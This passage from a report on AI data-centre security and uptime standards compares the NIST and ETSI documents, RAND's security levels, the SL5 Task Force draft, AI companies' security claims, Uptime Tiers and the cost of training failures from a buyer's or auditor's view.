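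One of the 14 headings matters particularly to auditors. Guo and Tomlinson argue that traditional audits, which record the state of a system on one day, do not suit facilities where models, data and software change constantly. They want automatic logs that trace data from its arrival to its effect on the model's weights. Nobody has a reliable general method for tracing how one document changed a large model's weights, so logging that effect is more a research goal than something an auditor could ask for next year, but logs of who opened which dataset, and when, are feasible.

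The proposed solutions fall into six groups:

- **Access.** Secure the gateway, screen prompts before they reach the model, and provide enough capacity to absorb surges.
- **Oversight.** Monitor how users, data and models behave, and keep the records that auditors will need.
- **Trust.** Check every user, device and program continuously, even inside the network. Use chips that verify start-up software, and confidential computing, which keeps data protected from the operator while a processor works on it.
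- **Human approval.** Require a person to sign off critical actions, such as putting a new model into service.
- **Fault tolerance.** Detect failures and recover from them with as little lost work as possible. In dynamic replay, the working machines recompute only the part of a training step that was lost, so the run need not return to its last checkpoint.
- **Design.** Build security and continuous compliance checks into the site from the start.

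These ideas are sensible, but an auditor could not test an operator against them because the draft lists no controls or required values. It also gives no figures for how much confidential computing would slow a large training run. Guo and Tomlinson present it as groundwork for later guidelines. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* describes the draft as voluntary for private companies, but warns that a final version could end up in federal purchasing rules or ordinary contracts, as earlier NIST documents did. It also notes that the draft makes operators, tenants and model owners share responsibility for security, but gives operators most of the work.

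The division between the draft and its planned companion, which is to cover the site, suppliers and staff, is untidy in places. Guo and Tomlinson describe the threats from suppliers and insiders at some length but give no rules for vetting either. They also note that an attack on power or cooling could stop the service, but leave the defence to the companion.

As of early December, more than two months after the deadline for comments, NIST does not appear to have issued a final version, a second draft or the companion. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center*, the notice for a July workshop, lists the missing subjects among its topics: suppliers, operational technology, construction, physical security and staff. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) began a revision of SP 800-82, its general guide to operational technology security. Operators can use the current version in the meantime.

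Since the deadline, NIST's publications on AI security have dealt more with attacks and incidents than with data centres. In October, NSA (2026) announced advice on preparing for AI-related incidents, issued jointly with NIST's AI centre and other agencies. On 2 November, NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) introduced a report on a workshop with more than 400 participants. "SI" stands for super intelligence. NIST plans to update its guide to incident response and to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

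A week later, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI systems, with comments open until 18 December. It could supply part of the common vocabulary the Foundation wants. But it focuses on attacks against AI agents, so an operator will probably still need its own names for events such as a tampered checkpoint.

### ETSI's requirements for the machines

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033, May 2026) comes closest to something an auditor could use. It is for designers of AI computing platforms in data centres and in smaller sites close to users. Such a platform has three layers: the hardware, the basic software such as the operating system, and the software on which AI applications run.

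Under ETSI's drafting rules, requirements use "shall" and recommendations use "should". The table gives some of the main ones.

| Subject | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Access and start-up | No remote access with full administrator rights, hardware debugging ports disabled after manufacture, secure boot to check start-up software | A check that nobody has tampered with a model before it runs |
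| Models and datasets | Confidentiality in storage and in transit | Decryption only on designated accelerators |
| Tenants | No tenant can use another's share of an accelerator or exceed its own quota | Separation in hardware rather than software |
| Logs | Records of events involving models and data, closed to unauthorised readers | Logs that nobody can alter afterwards |
| Attacks and failures | Recovery of interrupted training runs | Intrusion detection, control of abnormal traffic, a safe mode for recovery |

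Some items in the right-hand column are surprisingly basic. A platform that only runs finished models could meet every requirement in the table without a system for detecting intruders. A buyer who relies on the specification should therefore ask which recommendations the supplier followed.

ETSI covers the separation of tenants in much more detail than the Foundation, which studied a site with only one tenant. It deals less well with the networks that join thousands of accelerators. Most of its protections apply within a single platform, for example to the link between a server's main processor and its accelerators, and it offers no solution for inspecting traffic across a whole cluster.

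In an example of how to build the safe mode, ETSI recommends using the baseboard management controller to restore a platform after an attack. Guo and Tomlinson list the same controller as a serious security risk. A component that can repair a machine can also be used to take it over, so an operator who follows ETSI's example has to be sure that the attacker didn't enter through the controller.

An auditor could test some of the requirements in minutes, for instance by trying to log in remotely as an administrator to check that the ban on such access is enforced. Other requirements are ambiguous. ETSI requires the recovery service to restore a training run to the point at which the fault occurred, but the specification sets no limit on how much work may be lost. If an operator saves a checkpoint every hour and a machine fails 50 minutes after the last one, the operator must restart from that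 checkpoint and repeat 50 minutes of work. It is unclear whether that meets the requirement.

One annex contains a checklist that ETSI adapted from a standard for internet-connected consumer devices. The checklist therefore includes provisions on easy installation and on consumers' consent to the use of their data, which have little to do with a training cluster. Another annex describes the internal connections between security components, which a note calls "not testable" and only advisory. The document contains no test methods or pass marks.

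Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that ETSI was developing a method for assessing conformity with EN 304 223, its related standard for AI models and systems. The method would not cover TS 104 033, although some of the tests might also apply to it. ETSI (2026) says in its press release that TS 104 033 supports compliance with rules such as the EU's AI Act, but meeting the standard does not by itself prove compliance with the Act.

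ETSI also took the threat analysis unchanged from its earlier *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023), which came out before AI agents were in wide use. A buyer could reasonably combine the threats from NIST's newer draft with ETSI's testable requirements in a contract.

| Document | Scope | Status in December 2026 | Certification |
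|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation for American Innovation, gap analysis | How well general standards fit a single-owner training site, including physical security | Published in February 2026, with no official force | None. It recommends overlays and is not itself a standard |
| Guo and Tomlinson, NIST SP 800-239 | The computing environment, without the site, building, operational technology, supply chain or staff | Initial public draft, comments closed on 25 September 2026 | None. It has no list of controls to audit |
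| ETSI, TS 104 033 | The hardware and software of an AI computing platform | Published in May 2026, voluntary | No scheme of its own. An auditor could check many requirements individually under a contract |

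## Security levels and protection against state attackers

A site that can keep out a criminal gang may have no chance against a foreign intelligence service, so calling it "secure" means little without naming the attacker. The best-known scale for this in AI is the set of five Security Levels in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). For the report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from cracking passwords to a military takeover of the building.

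### RAND's five levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skills, and matched each class to a security level. Experts scored how feasible each method of theft was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND then assigned each safeguard to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it protects against. Eight methods scored 1 for every class up to criminal syndicates and higher for states, so an operator worried only about criminals can ignore them.

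| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, commercial security products, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Far fewer people with access to the weights, interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of security |
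| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers, who can mount more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most of the handful of operations that the most capable states put first | Weights on a completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. SL2 does not cover insiders, which RAND calls one of the biggest remaining risks for a system at that level. From SL3, the operator has to assume that the attacker may already have a badge or a password. From SL4, the operator can no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware for the most critical protections, and may have to change the data centre's layout.

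The levels measure protection against the theft of model weights, not against sabotage or outages. At SL5, security takes priority over availability. In RAND's example, an operator refuses to connect an outside device to the isolated network, although engineers need the device to fix a critical fault. A customer who mainly wants uptime could therefore be worse off at a site with a higher security level.

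RAND's level names can also be confused with those in ISA/IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems that has its own Security Levels 1 to 4. An operator that claims "SL3" for its cooling controls may be referring to that scale rather than RAND's.

RAND says its lists of safeguards are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, but work has started on turning them into standards. The agenda of a July workshop at NIST (2026) included talks on a RAND standard for SL3, a framework for data-centre security standards from NIST's AI centre, and an overlay for SL5. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the scale to the know-how behind the models, listing 44 methods of attack and setting five matching levels. Know-how is harder to guard than weights because a thief can pick some of it up from a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

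### The SL5 Task Force and its standard

The SL5 overlay comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025 within the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. About 100 engineers and security specialists from AI developers, government and data-centre companies work on its technical side. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March, and the SL5 Task Force (2026) updated the web edition on 4 June. The overlay is still at version 0.1 and has 43 controls from 10 families of SP 800-53.

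The attacker in the standard is a state operation equivalent to 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public knowledge. The operation can spend years and up to $1 billion on one target. The defender is typically an AI developer close to automating its own research. Such a developer gains more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it can accept cutting the model off from the internet.

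Thiergart and colleagues therefore put all the sensitive work on an isolated "SL5 Network". Smaller sealed areas within it, called "Weight Enclaves", hold the systems that access the weights directly. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave. Experiments that an AI model writes for itself run outside the enclaves, in confined machines on the wider isolated network.

The draft starts with buildings, hardware and workforce because an operator can't add them quickly. The task force wants developers to be able to adopt SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft leaves most other controls for later versions, which will build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information. An operator that met all 43 controls in the draft would therefore still fall short of SL5.

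### Which controls an auditor could test

Control SC-7(10) limits how fast data can leave an enclave. The limit has to be in hardware, so that an intruder who takes over every computer inside still can't raise it. If the weights take up two terabytes and the developer wants a thief to need five years to copy them out, the limit would be about 100 kilobits a second, which is roughly 2,000 words of plain text a second for all the model's users to share. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers and summarising results before they leave.

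Installing the limiting device might take weeks, but the layout takes years because each enclave has to fit in one facility and no network may connect two enclaves directly. A developer that wants to train a large model this way must find a single site with enough power for the whole run.

An auditor could test this control well by trying to send a large dummy file out and measuring the rate. At 100 kilobits a second, no more than 45 megabytes should get through in an hour. The auditor would also have to trace every cable that leaves the enclave, since a second way out would make the limit useless. Judging whether the limit is low enough is harder, because the standard sets no figure and a thief could shrink the weights before sending them. A copy at a quarter of the size would take 15 months to send instead of five years, and a page of research notes would take a fraction of a second.

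Control PE-19(1) deals with emanations, which general data-centre standards mostly neglect. The standard applies ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms used to handle their most sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Shielding must stop radio signals from leaving, and filters on the power supply stop a spy from learning anything from changes in the current. Wireless devices are banned. Control SA-4 also adds shielded racks inside the enclaves. These racks must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power.

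Every power cable, air duct and coolant pipe needs a hole in the shielding, so the architect has to plan the shielding before construction. An operator that added it later would probably have to shut down the hall. Engineers can test the shielding by putting a transmitter inside and measuring the signal outside.

The weak point is that the draft lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit the facility, whereas a government official accredits a government facility of this type. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance. A lender or insurer could reasonably insist on an outside examiner. That examiner would still lack some pass criteria, because the task force has not decided which emanations category should apply or whether the racks need the full 100 decibels.

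Control SA-4 also covers the purchase of accelerators. Normally the server's main processor can read an accelerator's memory, so whoever controls the server can read the weights. SL5 accelerators must be able to block this access, encrypt everything they send to one another, and prove to a remote computer that they are running approved firmware. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't provide enough protection, because they still rely on the main processor for some of it.

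A chip company has to include these features before it sends the design to the factory, which can be years before the first delivery, so a buyer who asks for them when ordering finished chips is too late. Few buyers are large enough to influence a chip design, so the task force may depend on a handful of developers and cloud companies asking for the same features.

The standard requires the buyer to test a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery, and an auditor could repeat the tests by trying to read protected memory from the server or to load unsigned firmware. Sampling can detect a missing feature, because every chip would lack it, but it is poor at detecting sabotage. If an attacker has altered 50 chips in a delivery of 50,000, a random sample of 100 has about a one in ten chance of including any of them, and the laboratory would still have to recognise the alteration.

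Staff vetting is the hardest control to test. Under PS-2 and PS-3, the operator gives every job one of five sensitivity levels and checks people accordingly. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and at the top two levels investigators also interview the person and their references. The operator repeats the checks every 13 to 18 months.

Only people at the top level may enter the most secure areas unescorted, and two of them must be present. To keep two on duty day and night, an operator needs at least nine such people working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and sickness. It needs more of them to escort repair technicians and anyone else who isn't at the top level. The operator has to start hiring and vetting these people well before the site opens.

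An auditor can check that every badge holder has a complete file and that nobody entered the area alone, but not whether any of those people works for a foreign intelligence service. Thiergart and colleagues admit that private vetting is inherently limited and may not be enough against the attacker they describe. An audit report on this control is therefore mostly evidence that the company followed its own procedure.

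### "Could plausibly thwart" as a pass mark

RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers its level is defined against, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. Thiergart and colleagues leave out the word "most", which makes their goal sound more ambitious than RAND's.

Auditors can't use either wording as a pass mark. No audit firm can hire 1,000 of the world's best hackers for several years to see whether they get in, and a lack of detected breaches proves little, because the best state hackers often go unnoticed for years. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought the SL3 safeguards were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable states.

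If a site stops nine out of ten serious attempts, an attacker who makes seven independent attempts has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. A site can therefore "thwart most operations" and still have its model weights stolen.

An auditor would do better to report on each control separately: the measured rate at which data can leave, the measured shielding, the results of the chip tests, and the number of staff with complete files. People who know how states attack should judge whether the controls meet SL5, but many of them work for governments and can't publish their reasons.

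Security also requires more than a usable standard. RAND studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries enforce security rules, and identified four elements: capable institutions, requirements, verification and enforcement. The task force has drafted some of the requirements. IAPS proposes that governments supply more of the rest. They would develop a standard in phases, from current best practice up to protection against states, and use it in their purchasing and export rules.

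### Cost, research speed and help from the state

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about safeguards that would slow down research. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a developer restricts access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about limiting the rate at which data can leave. Some called it a very useful defence with little effect on legitimate work, while others said it would be ineffective and do severe harm. The task force has sided with the supporters of the rate limit and made it the last line of defence.

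It addresses worries about speed mainly by confining the strictest rules to the enclaves. Outside them, researchers and AI models running experiments can still try out new code quickly. This should help with a lot of everyday work, but less with research that needs direct access to the weights, such as fine-tuning or studying a model's internal workings. Programmers can't write and run code interactively in an enclave, because every change must be tested and signed first. A researcher who now tries twenty small changes in an afternoon might manage two or three.

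Training across several sites is a bigger problem. The sites would have to exchange data on encrypted drives carried by hand, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make such training infeasible. As a speculative example, they suggest a training method that synchronises the sites once a day. Developers that have already spread their computing over several campuses have good reason to object, and the task force is asking for other ideas.

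The other main reply is that developers need only prepare now and can put off the costly restrictions until a model is valuable or dangerous enough. This makes the standard much easier to accept, but if a developer decides to impose the restrictions only after a model turns out to be dangerous, a thief has up to six months to steal it, and nobody can take back a stolen copy.

The timetable may also be too slow. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, the earliest that SL5 is supposed to be available. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, warns that on the present path developers will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

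The financial cost is uncertain because the draft contains no overall estimate. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, by the research non-profit MIRI, proposes using cheap enclosures, sensors, jamming and surprise inspections to stop leaks through emanations and similar routes in existing buildings. MIRI estimates that the materials would cost under 1% as much as the cluster, or less than $100 million for a $10 billion site. The design is for checking how someone else uses their chips, so the estimate may not apply to SL5. If it is even roughly right, though, shielding could be affordable, and lost research time would matter more than the expense.

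Better evidence may come from trials. According to MATS, a research training programme, the task force's team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading developers. Timing the same experiments inside and outside an enclave would be more useful than gathering further expert opinion.

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The task force agrees that help may be necessary, above all with vetting, because a private company can't search classified records. The US National Security Agency also certifies a stronger class of network encryption device that only governments and their contractors can get. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposes a national programme to reach SL5.

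RAND now considers an SL5 design buildable, but the design is only for running finished models, so it doesn't settle the argument about training. The proposed sites would have fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access, so a research team that changes its code every day could hardly work in one. RAND recommends the sites for uses such as national security and emergency response.

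### What AI companies say about their own level

Anthropic has published more on this than most. Its Responsible Scaling Policy ties the safeguards for each model to what the model can do, using AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are easy to confuse with RAND's levels. Anthropic intended its ASL-3 security standard to stop theft by non-state attackers. In May 2025 it narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders as well as insiders working for a state. RAND's SL3 covers insider threats, so a company could meet that version of ASL-3 without reaching SL3.

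Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reports that Anthropic's own security must now protect against insiders, and that its industry recommendation names RAND's SL4 and covers insiders up to and including the chief executive. He criticises the company for not clearly holding itself to the standard it recommends to others.

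Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that some of the strongest safeguards, such as those against states, would probably be "difficult or impossible" for one company to achieve alone, and cites RAND's 2024 conclusion about SL5 in support. The difficulty is real, and Anthropic deserves credit for saying so. But the explanation also suits a company that would rather not pay for SL4 while its competitors don't. RAND's conclusion was about SL5, so it is weaker support for holding back on SL4.

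OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also published or updated safety frameworks. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of these four companies and Anthropic sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. As of early December 2026, none of the five appears to have published an outside examiner's finding that it meets a particular RAND level. The last blunt public assessment, Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), stated that no company met SL3 but gave no evidence for individual companies.

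Companies have a good reason to keep the details of their defences secret, since those details would help an attacker. RAND recommends treating parts of the security system as secret from SL4 upwards. But a company could publish the level it was tested against, the date of the test and the name of the examiner without revealing how its defences work.

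## Uptime standards and what uptime means for AI work

RAND's security levels grade protection against theft, so a site at SL4 could still have frequent cooling failures. For power and cooling, buyers rely on older standards, which engineers wrote with banks, websites and office software in mind. These set requirements for keeping a building running when a part fails or needs repair. They suit sites that run finished models for users. They are less useful to a developer training a new model, because most interruptions to training start in the computers, while the standards mainly cover the equipment that powers, cools and connects them.

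### How to measure availability

Availability is the share of time for which a service works as promised. Engineers calculate it as

A = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

MTBF, the mean time between failures, is how long the service runs on average before it fails. MTTR, the mean time to repair, is how long staff take on average to restore it. A service that runs for 999 hours and then takes an hour to repair has an availability of 999/1,000, or 99.9%. A year has 8,760 hours, so 99.9% allows 8.76 hours of downtime a year, and 99.99% allows about 53 minutes.

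Average availability does not show how often power fails. Suppose one site loses power for 52 minutes once a year and another loses it for one minute every week. Both have an availability of 99.99%. If a training job takes half an hour to restart after each power cut, restarts take 26 hours a year at the site with weekly cuts and half an hour at the other.

Rare, long outages are also easy to miss. A site with one 11-hour outage every seven years averages 99.98% uptime, but its annual figure is 100% in six of those years. A buyer who asks only for last year's figure will probably not learn about the outage.

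Spare equipment raises availability a great deal if failures are independent. If two cooling pumps each work 99% of the time and either can carry the load alone, both are down together only 0.01% of the time, so the cooling works 99.99% of the time. Availability is lower than this if one event can stop both pumps, such as a fire in the room they share or a technician closing the wrong valve.

### The Uptime Institute's Tiers

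The best-known scale comes from the Uptime Institute, a company that certifies data centres but does not design, build or run them. It introduced its four Tiers in the mid-1990s. According to Uptime Institute (2021), each Tier sets a required result but lets the owner choose the equipment, and each includes all the requirements of the Tiers below it.

The table gives the main result for each Tier, along with the capacity and supply paths it requires. The capacity and supply paths come from a summary of the requirements by Siemens, which sells electrical equipment for data centres. N means just enough equipment to carry the full load, and N+1 adds one spare unit.

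| Tier | Main result | Capacity | Main power paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Dedicated space and cooling, battery-backed power, a generator | N | One |
| II | Spare units for critical power and cooling equipment | N+1 | One |
| III | Staff can shut down any part for maintenance while the computers keep running | N+1 | One active, one alternate |
| IV | The effects of a single failure stop short of the computers | N after any failure | Two active at once |

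Suppose a Tier III site needs four chillers and has five. A technician can shut one down for repair while the other four carry the load. If another chiller fails during the repair, only three are left and the computers may overheat. Unlike Tier III, Tier IV also requires the owner to put duplicate systems in separate compartments and keep the cooling running without a break.

DCD's *Understanding data center tier classifications* explains that only equipment permanently installed on the site counts towards a Tier, so an owner can't reach a higher one with rented generators. The Uptime Institute also doesn't treat the public grid as a reliable power source. Even Tier I includes a generator, and a 300-megawatt AI site would need about a hundred 3-megawatt generators, not counting spares.

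The Uptime Institute awards separate certificates for the design, the finished building and its operation:

- **Design documents.** Consultants review all the drawings. The certificate lasts two years, since an owner is supposed to go on and build the site.
- **Constructed facility.** Consultants visit the site, compare it with the drawings and watch tests, ending with one in which they "pull the plug".
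- **Operational sustainability.** Assessors look at staffing, training, maintenance, housekeeping and planning. A site without a Tier certificate can apply for a similar award, the Management & Operations Stamp of Approval.

A seller who advertises a "Tier III certified design" may have only the first of these. The Uptime Institute says that builders build more than 85% of designs incorrectly. It sells the inspections that find such mistakes, so the figure deserves some caution, but even a much lower one would justify asking for the constructed-facility certificate.

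Sellers also attach a percentage to each Tier. *Data Center Tiers*, a guide from the computer maker HPE, gives an expected uptime of 99.982% for Tier III, or 1.6 hours of downtime a year, and 99.995% for Tier IV, or 26.3 minutes. These percentages are not part of the current standard. The Uptime Institute removed all references to expected downtime in 2009 because the way people run a site can greatly affect its availability, however good the design. An 11-hour outage would use up seven years of the supposed Tier III allowance and 25 years of the Tier IV one. A buyer who wants 99.982% should get the operator to promise it in the contract, with compensation if uptime falls short.

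### ANSI/TIA-942 and ISO/IEC 22237

Two other families of standards have four levels similar to the Tiers. The trade body TIA publishes ANSI/TIA-942, whose ratings run from Rated 1, a basic configuration such as a company's IT room, to Rated 4, a fault-tolerant site. The other family is the European EN 50600, on which the international ISO/IEC 22237 is based. Their Availability Classes run from 1, with a single supply path, to 4, with several paths and fault tolerance.

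| | Uptime Institute Tiers | ANSI/TIA-942 | EN 50600 and ISO/IEC 22237 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Tier I to IV | Rated 1 to 4 | Availability Class 1 to 4 |
| Subjects | Power and cooling, with operations assessed separately | Also the building, cabling, fire protection, physical security and monitoring | Power, cooling and cabling, with separate classes for physical protection |
| Approach | Results, by any method | Minimum requirements and recommendations for each system | Requirements for each system, at a class the owner picks after a risk analysis |
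| Who certifies | Only the Uptime Institute | Independent firms | Independent firms, including BSI |

The three scales aren't interchangeable, though people treat them as if they were because the third and fourth levels of each rest on the same two ideas, maintenance without a shutdown and tolerance of faults. The first edition of ANSI/TIA-942, from 2005, had an annex that borrowed from the Uptime Institute's Tiers. *TIA releases 942-A*, by the cabling manufacturer Siemon, reports that people wrongly used the annex to "certify" sites to a Tier, and that TIA removed or updated much of the wording in the next edition. A buyer offered "Tier 3 equivalent" should ask who examined the site and which standard they used.

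Of the two American standards, ANSI/TIA-942 is more useful for someone who wants one document about the whole building, because its examiners also look at fire protection and doors. It is widely used, with more than 1,000 certifications in over 800 data centres (TIA, 2026). But none of the three families of standards limits how often the accelerators themselves may fail.

TIA has begun to adapt its standard to AI with an addendum on dense, fast cabling, electrical systems and liquid cooling. According to *Standards as the Foundation for Responsible AI Data Center Development* (Newman, 2026), many AI sites now have racks that draw more than 100 kilowatts. At that density, designers must allow for far less time to respond to a cooling fault. If a 100-kilowatt rack's cooling loop holds 50 litres of water and the pumps keep running but nothing removes the heat, the water warms by about half a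 degree Celsius every second, or 20 degrees in 42 seconds. Newman confirmed at the end of October that TIA was still developing the addendum, which it aims to publish in mid-2027. Until then, examiners will certify AI sites to ANSI/TIA-942 without it.

### DCE 9000 and the BSI mark

A good design doesn't help much if the batteries are faulty. TIA's proposed DCE 9000 is a quality management standard for companies that supply power distribution, battery systems, cooling and similar equipment. It follows the structure of ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, and borrows from its versions for telecommunications, aircraft and cars. TIA's *DCE9000 vs TL9000 Executive Brief* (2026) says the standard emphasises installation quality and whether equipment is ready for its first full tests on site.

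*Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), from the Uptime Institute's research unit, reports that some owners have turned to second-hand equipment, or to suppliers with no record in data centres, because generators, transformers and switchgear take so long to arrive. These substitutes are thought to have contributed to several failures, although the analysis names no sites.

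In spring 2026, TIA (2026) planned a draft of its data centre quality standard for September and certification for 2027. It announced the first draft on 14 October, and TIA's *Data Center Quality Management* invites the industry to comment on it. Telecompaper's *TIA releases first draft of data centre quality standard* gives the first quarter of 2027 as the target for the final version. The standard is therefore still a draft as of early December 2026, and no supplier can hold a certificate for it.

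More than 70 organisations are working on DCE 9000. Amazon Web Services and Oracle have joined, which matters because suppliers will take the certificate seriously if their largest customers ask for it. The certificate would cover a company's methods rather than its individual products, so a battery maker could pass an audit of how it traces defects and corrects their causes and still ship a bad battery.

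BSI's Mark of Trust, which a building contractor received in January, is already available. BSI's *Mark of Trust launched to meet global surge for data centers* (2026) describes one version for facilities and another for services, each made up of modules on subjects from business continuity to carbon and water. Companies can take the modules in any order. A site could presumably earn the mark for its water use before anyone had examined its generators, so a buyer needs to know which modules an operator holds.

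### Why training and serving differ

When a developer serves a finished model, many copies run on separate groups of accelerators. If one group fails, the gateway can send its requests to the others, so users notice only when many groups fail together, for instance when the building loses power. Availability is a sensible measure here because if the service is down for ten minutes, users lose about ten minutes of answers, plus the time it takes to reload the model.

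Training usually runs as one enormous job that a single failed part can stop. Customers don't notice, but the job has to restart from its last checkpoint and repeat the work done since, so developers have to decide how often to save checkpoints.

Suppose a cluster runs for M minutes on average between failures and has to pause for S minutes to save a checkpoint. If it saves every T minutes, it spends about S/T of its time saving. On average a failure comes halfway between two checkpoints, so the job repeats T/2 minutes of work every M minutes. The share of time lost is

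S/T + T/(2M)

Saving a training run more often adds pauses but reduces the work repeated after a failure. The total time lost is smallest when these two losses are equal, which happens when the interval between saves is T = √(2SM), where S is the time each save takes and M is the average time between failures. John Young published this formula in 1974.

With 186 minutes between failures and one minute to save a checkpoint, the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes. The cluster then spends 5% of its time saving checkpoints and another 5% repeating work lost in failures, for a total loss of about 10% before counting restarts. If each restart takes ten minutes, restarts add another 5% (10/186).

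An interval of 186 minutes between interruptions is realistic. In 2024 Meta reported that training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or once every 186 minutes on average. A later Meta study, *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis and colleagues, 2025), found 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days in one of the company's research clusters. At that rate, a job on 2,048 servers with eight GPUs each would fail about 13 times a day, or once every 108 minutes. Both rates fall within the daily-to-hourly range that Guo and Tomlinson report.

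The table applies Young's formula to these rates. Its last column assumes that each save pauses training for only five seconds. Some developers achieve this by copying the checkpoint to spare memory, then writing it to storage while training continues.

| Average time between failures | Best interval with a one-minute save | Time lost, one-minute save | Time lost, five-second save |
|---|---|---|---|
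| 24 hours | 54 minutes | 4% | 1% |
| 186 minutes | 19 minutes | 10% | 3% |
| 108 minutes | 15 minutes | 14% | 4% |
| 60 minutes | 11 minutes | 18% | 5% |

At the best interval between saves, the share of time lost is √(2S/M). To halve it, a developer can make saving four times as fast or failures four times as rare. Faster saving is often easier, since a buyer can order faster storage but has little influence over how often chips break. The formula is an approximation that becomes unreliable when failures come nearly as often as saves. Developers then need other methods, such as keeping spare servers running or recomputing only the part of a step that a failure destroyed.

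These losses can make a high Tier look like poor value for a training site. If a cluster of 50,000 accelerators rents for $2 per accelerator an hour, losing 10% of its time costs nearly $90 million a year, while an 11-hour cooling outage costs $1.1 million in idle machines. A developer might reasonably spend on storage and spare servers before buying a second set of generators.

Some builders seem to have reasoned this way. Donnellan and colleagues report that some large training sites were built quickly on designs like those for cryptocurrency mining, with relatively little protection against power and cooling failures. More recent evidence suggests a trend towards Tier III. Two decent arguments for the change are that overheating can damage chips that take months to replace, and that a building without backup power can't easily switch to serving customers when the training run ends. Donnellan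 and colleagues also warn that the work lost in a major power or cooling failure could become expensive, although nobody yet understands well how often these sites fail or why.

A developer who rents a cluster for training should ask what share of the paid time the cluster spent doing new, useful work, which most contracts don't measure. A cluster could be switched on and connected for 99.9% of the month and still lose 15% of the month to saving progress, repeating steps and restarting. The landlord can't supply this figure because it depends on the chips, the storage and the developer's own software.

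### How often data centres fail

The Uptime Institute has the longest-running public statistics on outages. In its 2025 survey, half of the operators had suffered an outage with some impact in the previous three years, down from 74% in 2020. About one operator in 20 had suffered a serious or severe one. The outage rate is now falling more slowly, and the Uptime Institute's *Improving outage trends mask growing risks* (2026) reports that the number of outages is still rising because there are more data centres. DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* (October 2026) also counts incidents and does not measure the risk at each site.

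Power caused 45% of the operators' most recent outages that had an impact, down from 54% a year earlier. Only 96 operators answered that question, which gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the fall may be due to chance. Within the power system, the most common cause was the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), the battery equipment that supplies power until the generators start. More than half of the operators said their latest major outage cost more than $100,000, and one in five said it cost more than $1 million.

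Human error matters at least as much as the equipment. In the Uptime Institute's 2026 survey, 92% of respondents said it had contributed at least a little to their significant outages. When asked how, 59% named staff who failed to follow procedures, far more than named understaffing or design flaws. In the 2025 survey, 87% of those with a recent outage thought better management, processes or configuration would have prevented it. These opinions were formed in hindsight, when it is easy to see what somebody should have done. Still, they support the Uptime Institute's decision to drop its downtime percentages and suggest the operations certificate deserves more attention than it gets.

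Donnellan and colleagues do not compare outages at certified and uncertified sites, or at Tier III and Tier IV sites, though a buyer of certificates would most like to see these comparisons. The Uptime Institute is better placed than anyone to make them, because it sells the certificates and collects the outage data. The analysis also does not yet focus on large AI sites, most of which opened too recently.

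### What certificates would have caught in two 2025 failures

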